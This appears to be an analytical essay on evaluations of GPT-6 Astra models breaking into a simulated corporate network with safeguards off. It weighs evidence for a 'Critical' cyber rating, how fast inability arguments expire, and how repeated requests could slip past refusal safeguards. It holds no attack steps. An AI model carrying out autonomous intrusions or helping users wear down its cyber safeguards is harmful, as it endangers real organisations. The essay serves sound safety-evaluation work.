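An unrelated fault in the institute's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The institute therefore doesn't treat Sol's failures as proof that it can't do the task.

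It is beyond reasonable doubt that the two Astra models can succeed on this network. They had 23 successes and no failures, and they had to work out their own methods. The institute reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

But all 23 runs were on the same network. They show how reliably the models break into Zero Energy, just as repeated attempts on one bug show how reliably an agent fixes that bug. For a claim about many networks, the sample size is one. If the institute had drawn Zero Energy at random from a large set of networks, one success would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model can break into at least 5% of them. But the institute didn't draw it at random, and Zero Energy differs from most companies' networks in ways that could make it easier or harder to break into.

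Several conditions made the attack easier. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching. The testers had switched off one of its security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. Other conditions may have made it harder. The models had no internet access and no employees to trick, and the network had none of the neglected old equipment that many companies have. Zorz also points out that the network was small and didn't use cloud services, which is unusual today.

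The institute also turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Turning off the safeguards was the right choice for an inability argument, since the developer is supposed to show that the model can't do harm even without them.

### Does it support "Critical"?

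OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical, and the institute says its results support the rating. According to Thesis9, the institute's reason is that the models, given only a high-level goal, devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. This is the second way a model can qualify as Critical under OpenAI's definition.

The weakest part of that case is "end-to-end". An attack on a company normally includes getting in from outside, and the setup error let the models skip some of that work. The institute describes their starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold. Security teams often plan on this basis because outsiders do get footholds, so the result is still alarming. But an attack that starts from a foothold isn't strictly end-to-end. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Someone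 could also question whether the network was fully "hardened", since one of its protections was off and nobody was monitoring it.

Even so, I think the institute is right to say "support". The models did the rest of the attack without a planted route, and OpenAI had other evidence for the rating. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra found two zero-day flaws by itself, broke out of a web browser's sandbox, and took full control of a hardened operating system.

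Those results concern real software, so they are also relevant to the first route, but they cover too few programs to establish "many". Irregular's tests add some breadth. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real systems but none in the top category, "Elite". This refutes any claim that it solved every challenge, but not "all severity levels", because how hard a flaw is to find doesn't determine how much damage it can do.

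Headlines about a five-hour break-in encouraged people to infer more than the tests showed. Five hours was the best of 12 runs. Some coverage also compared it with the five months the institute spent building the network, but building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. The tests don't show that the model can break into any given company.

### How long an inability claim lasts

The AI Security Institute's earlier test network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Until April 2026, no publicly released model had finished it, so a developer could have argued from every available result that models couldn't take over even an easy network unaided. That month the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in three of ten attempts and had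 completed 22 steps on average.

A modest improvement in a model can take a long attack from apparently impossible to fairly likely, for the same reason that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses abruptly. If a model has an independent 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it finishes the attack about 3% of the time, and ten attempts will probably all fail. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30% of the time, which matches Mythos Preview's completion rate, and at 98% it finishes more than half the time. This calculation is crude, but it shows why testers should record how far an attack gets as well as whether it succeeds. If two models each fail all ten attempts, one that usually reaches step 20 is much closer to succeeding than one that usually stops at step 3.

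Seven months after the April report, two models succeeded every time on a network that the institute considers significantly harder. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

OpenAI's claims also went out of date quickly. In April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach "High". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical.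 OpenAI thus admitted that the inability argument had failed, but did not claim that anyone had proved the capability.

A developer can express a safety margin as time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Suppose a developer considers its model safe because the dangerous tasks are four times as long as those the model can complete. At the slower rate, the developer's next models would close that gap in 16 months, and at the faster rate in a little over nine. The original model's margin can also shrink if somebody writes better software for it, so the developer needs to repeat the tests even if it hasn't changed the model.

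### When the model can do it

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause a harm, it has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cyber requests, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

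Safeguards also have to withstand repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a user who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer, though a completed attack may need hundreds. OpenAI also monitors high-risk accounts and applies stricter limits to them, so a user's tenth request may be less likely to succeed than the first. The refusal rate doesn't show how well that works against a patient attacker with several accounts, and the Zero Energy runs didn't test it because the safeguards were off.
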